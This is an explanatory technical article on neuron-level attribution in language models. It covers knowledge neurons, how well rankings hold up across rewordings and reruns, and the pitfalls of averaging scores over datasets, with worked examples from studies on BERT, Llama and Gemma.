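| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative, so a 29 per cent fall would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 35 per cent. That is a substantial effect for four neurons, though it might not change the model's answer.

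Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, but only 0.019 on passages that mentioned the subject alone. The neurons therefore respond to more than the templates used to find them.

The second filter turns a score for a single prompt into one for a small set of prompts. With nine prompts, a neuron must reach the cutoff on at least seven. The filter discards a neuron that has the highest score on six prompts but falls just below the cutoff on the other three. Dai and colleagues justify this by assuming that different wordings share the neurons that express the fact, and that neurons specific to one wording carry other information, such as grammar. The filter is a reasonable way to look for neurons linked to a fact, but it is less suitable for explaining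 one answer, because a neuron that helped with only that wording still helped produce that answer. The surviving neurons also can't show that attribution is stable, since the filter has already removed the unstable ones.

### Do the neurons store facts?

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. BERT had to choose the correct word in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. The researchers put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that passed the filters.

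Neuron 1,094 in layer 9 appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Neuron 2,096 in layer 10 appeared for 93 per cent of combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of combinations with "that". Setting neuron 1,094 to zero lowered the probabilities of other plural words not used in the search, such as "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often accompanies plural nouns but can describe a singular one, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

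This is about as stable as a neuron could be across contexts, but suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between the correct and incorrect forms. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons express patterns of words and don't store knowledge. Dai and colleagues had expected their method to work for other kinds of knowledge, so the grammar result is consistent with the attribution scores. However, it undermines the inference that a fact is stored in the few neurons that affect the answer.

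Niu and colleagues also tested a different technique, which edits facts by changing MLP weights. They changed GPT-2 XL's advice for a toothache from seeing a dentist to seeing a lawyer, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit can therefore apply to one wording only, though the test doesn't show whether attribution would find different neurons for the two phrases.

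Setting high-scoring neurons to zero had weak effects in other models too. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein used the scoring method of Dai and colleagues on three small models they had fine-tuned for classification and question answering. They scored the neurons separately for each input and set the 100 highest-scoring ones to zero. On a fact-checking task, two of the models kept about 68 per cent of their original predictions. In the other seven combinations of model and task, the models kept at least 94 per cent. So even when the neurons were chosen for the exact input, the prediction often didn't depend on them, perhaps because other neurons could take over or because the attention blocks supplied most of the relevant information.

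A more recent challenge is that some neurons score high for nearly every fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the attribution in one layer of 3,072 neurons, using 20 prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from a group of 27 that the study had already identified as "routing" neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The study's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards function words, such as "the" and "of", and that the fact itself arrives through attention.

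The increase is surprising, because ablating a single neuron with a positive score should lower the target. The lists may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the 20 neurons may have interacted. Either way, the result shows a gap in the original filter, which only checks whether a neuron appears for most wordings of one fact. A neuron that appears for every fact would also pass. However, Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between different relations in BERT, so such neurons can't explain most of their results.

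*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, also uses two filters. It concludes that differences in activation are crucial for finding neurons tied to particular knowledge. A counterfactual baseline would help for the same reason.

### When the neurons depend on the wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption behind the filter directly. They used ParaRel's rewordings with GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, found a set of neurons for each wording separately, and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

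consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D, E}. Only one of the five neurons, B, appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. A stricter version that counted only neurons found for every wording would give 0. The researchers chose the more lenient version so that errors in the attribution would matter less.

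The study classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. It used three attribution methods so that the result wouldn't depend on one. The same 42 per cent of facts were inconsistent under all three methods in GPT-2, as were 55 per cent in Llama 2 and 77 per cent in Llama 3. Even the facts classed as consistent had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.19 in Llama 3, so more than four-fifths of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

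We can't tell from these figures alone whether the model uses different neurons or the methods make different mistakes. Agreement between the methods helps only a little, because methods that all rely on gradients could make the same mistakes. A useful control would be to recalculate the consistency after a trivial change to the prompt, such as adding a comma.

Chen, Cao and colleagues set to zero the weights of the neurons found for one wording and measured how well this erased the fact, with higher scores for better erasure. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, the erasure score was 0.34 on the same wording but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. When they suppressed or amplified the neurons instead, the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact again affected the answer to that wording considerably more than neurons found for other wordings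 did. Random errors in the attribution scores wouldn't produce this pattern, so at least part of the difference between wordings is real.

The researchers suggest that attention selects different neurons for different wordings. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a question, the neurons found for that question lost much more activation than the neurons found for other wordings. This fits their explanation, but almost any neuron whose activation depends on information from earlier tokens would behave the same way.

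Some neurons do seem to matter across wordings, even for inconsistent facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues tried two ways of erasing a fact from all its wordings at once. Zeroing every neuron found for any wording raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40 in Llama 3, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. They then ranked neurons by

0.7 × average − 0.3 × standard deviation

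where both are taken over a neuron's "activation scores" for the different wordings. This favours neurons with steadily high scores. Erasing the top neurons gave 0.30 on other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9 per cent. A list made for a single wording can therefore miss neurons with a broader role, while including others that work only for that wording.

Neurons for arithmetic may be more stable, since the rankings in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* recovered known addition neurons from several kinds of question. But each ranking was an average over many prompts, which would hide differences between individual questions.

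### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on reruns. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating one item when they write long lists. When asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest model named 47, mostly correctly, and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

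The researchers recorded six generations that ended in a loop, which they call captures, from each of two models, E4B and 31B. For each capture, they scored the neurons in one layer by gradient times activation, using the log probability of the token that continued the loop as the target. They then compared the resulting neuron rankings.

| Captures compared | E4B, rank correlation | E4B, top-100 overlap | 31B, rank correlation | 31B, top-100 overlap |
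|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same prompt | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| From different prompts | 0.007 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.198 |

E4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so two random lists of 100 would share about one neuron. The real lists shared about ten, if the overlap is the share of the 100 neurons that two lists have in common. That is well above chance but far too low to treat one capture's list as the neurons responsible for looping. Most of the disagreement already appeared between reruns of the same prompt, and changing the prompt made little difference.

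But the model chose its words partly at random, so two captures from one prompt could contain different text and get stuck on different words. A rerun could therefore change both the input and the target, and a per-instance score depends on both. The figures show that a list from one loop is a poor guide to another, but not whether the list was right for its own loop.

Lazaridis and colleagues still used the rankings to find edits that reduced looping. They removed the output of three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in 31B. In E2B, the smallest model, they reversed the sign of one neuron's output and amplified another's. In a fourth model, 26B, which divides much of its MLP computation among separate blocks called experts, they switched off three experts instead of neurons. They then tested the edited models on prompts and random seeds that they hadn't used to choose the edits.

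| Model | Loops before the edit | Loops after the edit | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 96 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 | 96 |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | 96 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 96 |
| Total | 46 | 12 | 384 |

Unstable rankings could still lead to useful edits because they only supplied candidates. The researchers tried different numbers of neurons and kinds of edit, ran the model to see how often it looped, and kept what worked. This method only requires a list to contain useful neurons more often than chance. The E4B edit needed three neurons, and the order of the other 10,237 in the layer made no difference.

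An edit can also work without undoing the computation that the score describes. The score describes a model that is already looping, but the edit acts on every token, so it can prevent the loop from starting. In E2B, ablating layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the repeated token, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12.

The experiments on 31B suggest that neurons specific to one prompt can be useful. Removing the top 1,000 neurons from a capture about the television series *Firefly* together with the top 100 from one about *The Wire* cut loops from 13 to 0 in 64 generations on the prompts used for development. Removing only the neurons that ranked high for both left 9 to 11 loops. A filter like the one Dai and colleagues used would have kept only these shared neurons. But the shared lists had at most 33 neurons, which may explain much of the difference.

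The success of the edits also varied. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each one with five random edits of the same kind and size in the same layers. They ran the comparison with the models' optional reasoning before answering switched on and then off. The E4B edit beat all five random edits in both settings. The 31B edit did so with reasoning on and the E2B edit with it off, but the 26B edit didn't in either setting. The E2B edit also made some lists less complete.

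Four of the six test prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and all the loops occurred on those four. When the researchers allowed for variation between prompts, they could no longer rule out a zero effect for any single model, although the overall reduction in loops remained clear. The edits seem to work on reworded prompts, but there is little evidence that they would prevent loops on unrelated tasks.

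### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two lists differ, the researcher first holds the text fixed by putting everything the model wrote before the target token into the prompt. Calculating the scores twice with the same software and settings should then give the same results, apart from small rounding errors. Next, the researcher changes one thing at a time, such as the baseline, the number of integration steps or the wording, to see which change reorders the list.

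If the order of the neurons changes with the wording, the scores may be inaccurate. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of random neurons by up to 2 in either direction and measured how steeply the probability of the correct answer changed. Integrated gradients correlated with these slopes at 0.54 in Llama 2 7B and 0.73 in Llama 2 13B. Yu and Ananiadou's direct scores correlated at 0.65 in the 7B model and 0.11 in the 13B model. A slope isn't the same as an ablation effect, so these figures probably overstate the errors, but they show that a method's accuracy can vary a lot between similar models.

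To check for such errors, the researcher ablates each neuron on either list, one at a time, on both wordings. Two lists of 100 that share ten neurons contain 190 different ones, so this takes 380 runs, plus a normal run of each wording. A neuron might score 1.2 on one wording and 0.1 on the other, while ablating it lowers the target by 0.7 and 0.6. That neuron matters about equally on both wordings, and the disagreement comes from errors in the scores. A cutoff can also make the lists disagree when the scores are accurate, so it helps to look at neurons that just missed the second list.

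Interchangeable neurons have to be tested together, because ablating them one at a time may show no effect on either wording. The researcher takes the neurons that appear on only one of the two lists and, using the first wording, ablates those from the first list, those from the second, and then both groups together. Falls of 0.5, 0.5 and 4 logits would mean that each group can largely make up for the loss of the other. Which group ranks higher may then be almost arbitrary, and a small change in wording could reverse the order.

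If the model computes the answer differently for the two wordings, the same test should give another pattern. On the first wording, the falls might be 3 logits for the first wording's list, 0.1 for the second's and 3.1 for both together. On the second wording, the second list should have the large effect. This could easily happen if the researcher replaced the Dallas question with "What is the capital of Texas, the state containing Dallas?" The model no longer has to work out the state, so neurons that link Dallas to Texas may contribute much less. Each list would then be correct for its own wording, and averaging them could produce an explanation that fits neither.

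## Scoring one answer compared with ranking neurons over a dataset

Averaging neuron scores over two wordings of a question can produce a list of neurons that explains neither answer, and averaging over thousands of prompts carries the same risk. Suppose neuron A scores 5 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, while neuron B scores 0.6 on every prompt. B ranks higher because its mean is 0.6 and A's is 0.5, even though A contributes more than eight times as much as B on one prompt in ten.

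The mean estimates how far the target would fall on average across the dataset if a researcher ablated the neuron on every prompt. But anyone who used the ranking to explain one of A's prompts would start with the wrong neuron.

### What averaging hides

The mean is only one way to summarise a neuron's scores. The table adds a third invented neuron, C, which scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half.

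| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean of the absolute scores | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Square root of the mean squared score | 1.58 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean over prompts with a nonzero score | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share of prompts with a score above 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Each neuron comes first in at least one row, so which neuron is "the most important in the dataset" depends on which summary the researcher chooses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which attributes outputs to learned pieces of a model's weights instead of neurons, uses two of these ideas. It divides each total by how often the piece matters, which is similar to averaging only over the inputs where the piece is active. It also calculates a version that ignores signs, because positive and negative contributions can cancel across a dataset.

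Real neurons can be as uneven as neuron A. Yamamoto and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to questions about everyday life in 16 countries. The top neuron in Gemma 3 12B, which is in an attention block and not an MLP, had a positive score on only 29 per cent of the questions they examined. They used its highest score over all token positions, so on the other 71 per cent its score wasn't positive anywhere in the prompt. The top neuron for Iran had a positive score on only 38 per cent of the questions about Iran.

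Averaging can also merge separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. They scored the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged the scores, and kept the top 5 per cent.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
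|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit was nearly useless for the other task, so the model apparently handles the two differently. The circuit from the mixture worked for both tasks because it contained parts of both circuits. It shared 15 per cent of its connections with only the addition circuit and 55 per cent with only the box circuit. Someone who didn't know that the dataset was a mixture could easily take the high faithfulness as evidence of a single mechanism.

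### Neurons that encode a property

Some rankings are based on a probe rather than on the model's output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from the activations of the model's neurons. The neurons that help the probe most rank highest.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this approach, mainly on a multilingual version of BERT. By "neuron" they mean one of the 768 numbers that represent a word at a given layer. They compared rankings from two kinds of probe with a simple ranking that needs no probe:

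r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Here q(z) is a neuron's average value over all words with label z, such as "past tense", and the sum covers every pair of labels. A neuron ranks high if its average value differs a lot between labels.

Researchers usually judge such a ranking by measuring the probe's accuracy on the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. In some of their 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own.

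The more serious problem for attribution is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. To test this, the researchers moved the top neurons towards the values typical of another label:

h_new = h + α × (q(z′) − q(z))

where α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. They then checked whether the model's output changed in that property alone, for instance from "makes" to "made". For grammatical gender in Spanish, they changed 50 neurons in layer 2, chosen by the simple ranking. The model then got 49 per cent of the words wrong, and 37 per cent of all its outputs were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors on only 1 per cent of the words, none of them of the intended kind.

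In most cases, the simple ranking produced more of the intended changes with fewer neurons than either probe. The probe that was generally more accurate had the less effective ranking. This is good evidence that encoding a property is different from using it. However, the model could see each word it had to output, so the experiment tests how it reproduces words, not how it predicts them. The simple ranking doesn't measure use either. A neuron whose average is 3 for the past tense and 1 for the present will rank high even if its gradient is zero and nothing later in the model depends on it.

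### Averaged attribution scores

Averaging per-instance scores avoids this problem because each score includes the gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues calculate a weighted total over a dataset D:

S(u, D) = Σ_q P(y_q | x_q) × score(u; x_q, y_q)

P(y_q | x_q) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer to question q. It weights each question's score, on the idea that scores are more reliable when the model is confident in the right answer. But the score already uses the gradient of this probability, which contains the probability as a factor, so the factor counts twice. For the same effect on the log probability, a question whose correct answer has a probability of 90 per cent gets nine times the weight of one at 30 per cent.

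After subtracting the scores from the control prompts, the researchers select the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons and the top 0.2 per cent of attention units. They then remove any that also rank in the top 1 per cent on a reading test whose answers are country names. This is meant to exclude neurons that respond to the word "Iran" but are unrelated to knowledge of Iranian life. They select the neurons using questions about food, sport and work, and test them on other subjects, such as education and family.

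Onami and colleagues take a plain average and set the top 0.5 per cent to zero, again including attention units. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Normal | Selected neurons at zero | Same number of random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life in 16 countries | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Cultural knowledge, second benchmark | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
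| General common sense | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Chinese law | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| US law | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Swiss law | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

The first three rows come from Yamamoto and colleagues, who selected 4,268 neurons, and the others from Onami and colleagues, who selected 5,570. In both studies, the selected neurons matter much more than random ones, but their function is less clear. In Llama, the "culture" neurons also lowered accuracy on common sense by 25 points. The effect was more specific in Gemma 3 12B, where accuracy fell by 26 points on everyday life and by only 5 on common sense.

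The legal results look even stronger, but the model probably scored zero on the multiple-choice test because it had stopped answering in the expected form. If it had only forgotten the law, it could still have guessed some of the answers. The random controls are also erratic, since silencing random neurons raised accuracy on Chinese law by 21 points and lowered it on Swiss law by 25.

Onami and colleagues then compared the selected neurons across seven tasks, which also included mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. In Llama, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons were in the top 0.5 per cent for all seven, so more than a third of the neurons selected for any one legal test were not specific to law. Silencing all the neurons selected for a single task usually brought accuracy close to zero on almost every task. When the researchers left out the shared neurons, silencing the rest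 mainly affected the task they were selected for. Across models, the number of shared neurons ranged from none of 1,305 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to the 2,055 in Llama.

These selections contain thousands of neurons because smaller ones had little effect. In the two models for which Onami and colleagues show the details, silencing up to the top 100 neurons hardly changed average accuracy, which fell sharply only between about 100 and 1,000 neurons. Individual questions could still have depended on a few neurons. If ten questions each relied on a different neuron, silencing any one of the ten would change only one answer.

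### Learning one ordering for every set size

A list of averaged scores gives the order in which to keep neurons, but nothing in the calculation ensures that the top 50 work well as a set. Redundant neurons may all rank high even if one of them would be enough. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026), Arora and colleagues instead learn an ordering by testing sets directly. They start with a score of zero for every component of the model, then repeat the following steps:

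1. Choose a set size k at random, along with a random input and its counterfactual.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's value mixed between the two inputs, using the component's weight for the real input and the remainder for the counterfactual.
4. Measure how well the model keeps its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve the result.

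The weights in step 2 come from

α_u = σ(s_u + c_k)

where s_u is the component's score and σ is the function inside SiLU. The algorithm finds the shift c_k that makes the weights add up to k. For example, suppose four neurons have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. For k = 2, the shift is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. For k = 1, the shift is about −1.69 and they are 0.58, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.02.

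Reducing k lowers every weight but keeps the order, so each smaller set fits inside the larger ones like a Russian doll, which explains the name. One round of training therefore covers every set size. Earlier methods that learn which components to keep must train separately for each size, and the researchers estimate that this took about 50 times as much computation for a full range of sizes.

The method is closely related to the earlier ones. Its first gradient equals the activation gradient multiplied by the difference in activation, calculated in a model whose components already have mixed values. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, its expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. Its advantage comes from further training, which can take into account how components work together.

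The version that ranks connections had a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's leaderboard and 1 for a perfect copy of the model. However, this result is little evidence of how well the method ranks neurons. In a separate test with MLP neurons at each token position in Llama 3.1 8B, the method again had the best CPR. On compactness, which gives more weight to small sets, it was ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the kind of unit. Choosing small values of k more often during training put it ahead but lowered its CPR.

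The learned ranking applies to a whole dataset. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict scores for a particular example, but leave this for future work. One could run the current algorithm on a single pair of inputs, but their tests on neurons used 5,000 training steps, whereas gradient times activation needs one backward pass.

### From single lists to neuron communities

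Another approach keeps the list for each prompt and looks for neurons that repeatedly appear together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues did this for ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored Llama 3.1 8B's neurons at the last token by the absolute value of gradient times activation and kept the top five in each layer. They left out the last two layers, where even a single prompt's scores were spread over more neurons.

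They then built a graph in which each neuron is a point, and linked neurons that shared lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1 per cent of a million lists. By chance, they should appear together about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 10. If they appear together 200 times, the count is 10 standard deviations above expectation. Two neurons that each appear on 30 per cent of the lists should share about 90,000, so an extra 200 would be within chance variation. The researchers kept links that were at least 8 standard deviations above expectation and involved at least five shared prompts.

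A clustering algorithm then divided the graph into groups, which the paper calls communities. Because no single group size is correct, the researchers ran the algorithm at six levels of detail and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They then ran the tests described earlier on new prompts, so a group derived from millions of prompts can still pass or fail on each new one.

A group of neurons could explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. In a smaller version of the experiment, shuffled groups could do so on about 3 per cent. A single group explained at least four layers on 8.7 per cent of prompts, and at least twelve on 3.3 per cent. Groups limited to 16 neurons still explained at least one layer on 6.7 per cent.

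These are large numbers of prompts, but a prompt counts as "explained" if a group accounts for what one layer contributes, even if the other 31 layers are unexplained. For nearly nine prompts in ten, the method found no such group. Shilov and colleagues point out that a small group may still exist for these prompts. The scores could have missed the right neurons, or the clustering could have separated them. Looking only at the last token also excludes groups that work across several positions, such as neurons that detect "Dallas" and pass information about its state to the end of the question.

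The researchers had a language model classify 5,281 of the groups. It found that 42 per cent mainly completed common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20 per cent kept the model from overusing a particular word. Only 4 per cent were for retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, copying from the prompt and arithmetic. Those groups covered 3 per cent of the explained prompts. The classification may contain errors, but it suggests that a catalogue of groups would seldom help with a question like the one about Dallas.

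When a group covers the behaviour, it can help explain a single answer. After "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", the model predicts 47. Ablating a group of 42 neurons changes the prediction to 43. The same group is also involved in converting units, as when the model gives 112 kilometres as 68 miles. Scoring only the factorization prompt might have identified many of these neurons, but it wouldn't have shown that the model uses them for other kinds of multiplication.

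In the earlier check against known addition neurons, averaged scores recovered 60.7 per cent of the relevant neurons for plain addition and 93.3 per cent for weekdays, with hours and months in between. This supports using averaged scores to find neurons with a known function, but the list for one prompt would probably contain fewer of these neurons.

### "Always on" neurons

Some neurons appear on the lists for many unrelated prompts. Shilov and colleagues call a neuron "always on" if it is among the top five in its layer for more than 20 per cent of prompts. A neuron chosen at random from the 14,336 in a layer would be among the top five for about 0.03 per cent of prompts. They found 17 always-on neurons and removed them from the groups.

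In the scores for one answer, a neuron that also scores high on unrelated prompts can look the same as one that is specific to the question. It can have a high activation, a steep gradient and a large effect when ablated. Its description may also seem to fit, since a reader who expects to find Texas can often see a connection. Only by testing other prompts can we find out that the neuron scores as high for a recipe or a line of code.

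Several other studies describe the same problem under different names, including "common neurons" that promote answer letters and "routing" neurons that score high for nearly every fact. The neurons that Onami and colleagues found in all seven tasks are probably similar, though the lists needn't match because the cutoffs differ. Always-on neurons could also push neurons specific to a single answer off that answer's list.

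A researcher can easily identify always-on neurons by scoring the model on 100 unrelated prompts and counting how often each neuron makes the list. A neuron that is always on by the 20 per cent rule should appear on about 20 or more of the lists, while most neurons will appear on none. The prompts should vary in subject and format, because neurons for answering multiple-choice questions would look always on if every prompt were a multiple-choice question.

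An explanation should still include always-on neurons, because the answer may depend on them. It is clearer to list them separately, with their scores, and to repeat the main tests with and without them.

### Matching neurons to a prompt

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ranked neurons over a dataset, then worked out which of the ranked neurons should matter for a given prompt. They studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models. For each neuron, they replaced the activation at the last token with its value on a different problem, measured the effect on the probabilities of the two answers, and averaged over prompts. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. Around 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers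 analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which the paper calls heuristics. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 activates strongly on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it promotes those numbers. No such neuron can produce 158 by itself, but several rules that each promote a different set of numbers can together make 158 the most likely answer.

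To match neurons with rules, the researchers compared the problems on which each neuron contributed most to the correct answer with the problems that fit each rule. If the overlap was above 0.6, they counted the neuron as following the rule. They matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

They then tested whether the rules predicted which problems the neurons mattered for. For each rule, they ablated the matching neurons and measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. The model had answered all of these problems correctly before the ablation. Accuracy usually fell more on the problems that fit the rule. So neurons from an averaged ranking can matter much more for some prompts than for others, and a simple rule can often predict which prompts those are.

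The averaged ranking could still leave out neurons whose rules apply to few problems. If answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, only about 3 per cent would fall between 150 and 180, so a neuron with an effect of 1 on those problems and 0 elsewhere would average 0.03. This is harder to judge because the study measures effects as relative changes in probability. Raising the other problem's answer from 0.01 to 1 per cent counts as a change of 99, while raising it from 10 to 50 per cent counts as 4. A few prompts on which that answer started out very unlikely could therefore dominate a neuron's average.

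For a single problem, a natural next step is to compare the neurons whose rules fit it with the neurons that score high on it. A neuron in both groups has a known role and a measured contribution. A high-scoring neuron that matches no known rule may always be active, or may follow a rule that nobody has identified.

### Which level to use

Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires scoring its neurons on the exact input that produced it. Other prompts are useful for identifying always-on neurons and checking descriptions, but the ablations that support the explanation have to use the original prompt. The conclusion should also be limited to that prompt. For example, an audit of one answer can support the claim that 30 neurons raised the logit of "Austin" on that prompt, but not the claim that they are the model's Texas neurons.

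**Claiming a general mechanism** requires many prompts, but it is better to score each one separately before averaging. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences in the active and passive voice. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. For the questions about boxes, a circuit that Qwen2.5 7B used for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced attention circuits one prompt at a time and found that those in GPT-2 depended strongly on the order of two names in the prompt.

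Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts with similar attribution scores and averaging only within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether each group's circuit fails on the other groups' prompts. They experimented on connections between large components, but the same procedure would work with neuron scores.

A claim about a mechanism also needs tests on other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of neurons, across six tasks and five models. The larger components were consistent within a task but not specific to it, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage. Neurons were more specific but much less consistent within a task. New prompts of the same kind are therefore likely to be the harder test for neurons. Researchers ran this kind of test when they scaled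 neuron 8,079 on all 50 questions about state capitals.

An edit to a neuron affects every input, so a researcher choosing which neuron to edit needs to consider both the prompts where the behaviour should change and those where it shouldn't. The difference between a neuron's average scores on the two sets is a useful starting point. Suppose the behaviour occurs only on the prompts where A is active. A's difference is 5 − 0 = 5, while B's is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so A is the better candidate despite its lower overall mean. To change one fact, it is also better to select neurons that score high on most wordings of it than to use the list for one wording.

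Rankings of single neurons can be too unstable to trust without further tests. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) calculated each neuron's causal importance for reasoning separately on each half of a dataset. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.059 in one setting and −0.366 in another. The study concludes that the effects of individual neurons were too small to measure reliably, while those of attention heads were large enough.

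It may therefore be safer to use neuron scores to choose larger parts of the model, such as weight matrices. Yamamoto and colleagues counted the culture neurons in each weight matrix of Gemma 3 12B, then trained the model on two unrelated language tasks while updating only about 10 per cent of its parameters. Accuracy on cultural questions fell when they updated the matrices with the most culture neurons. When they updated matrices with none, that accuracy hardly changed, and the model still improved at the new tasks.
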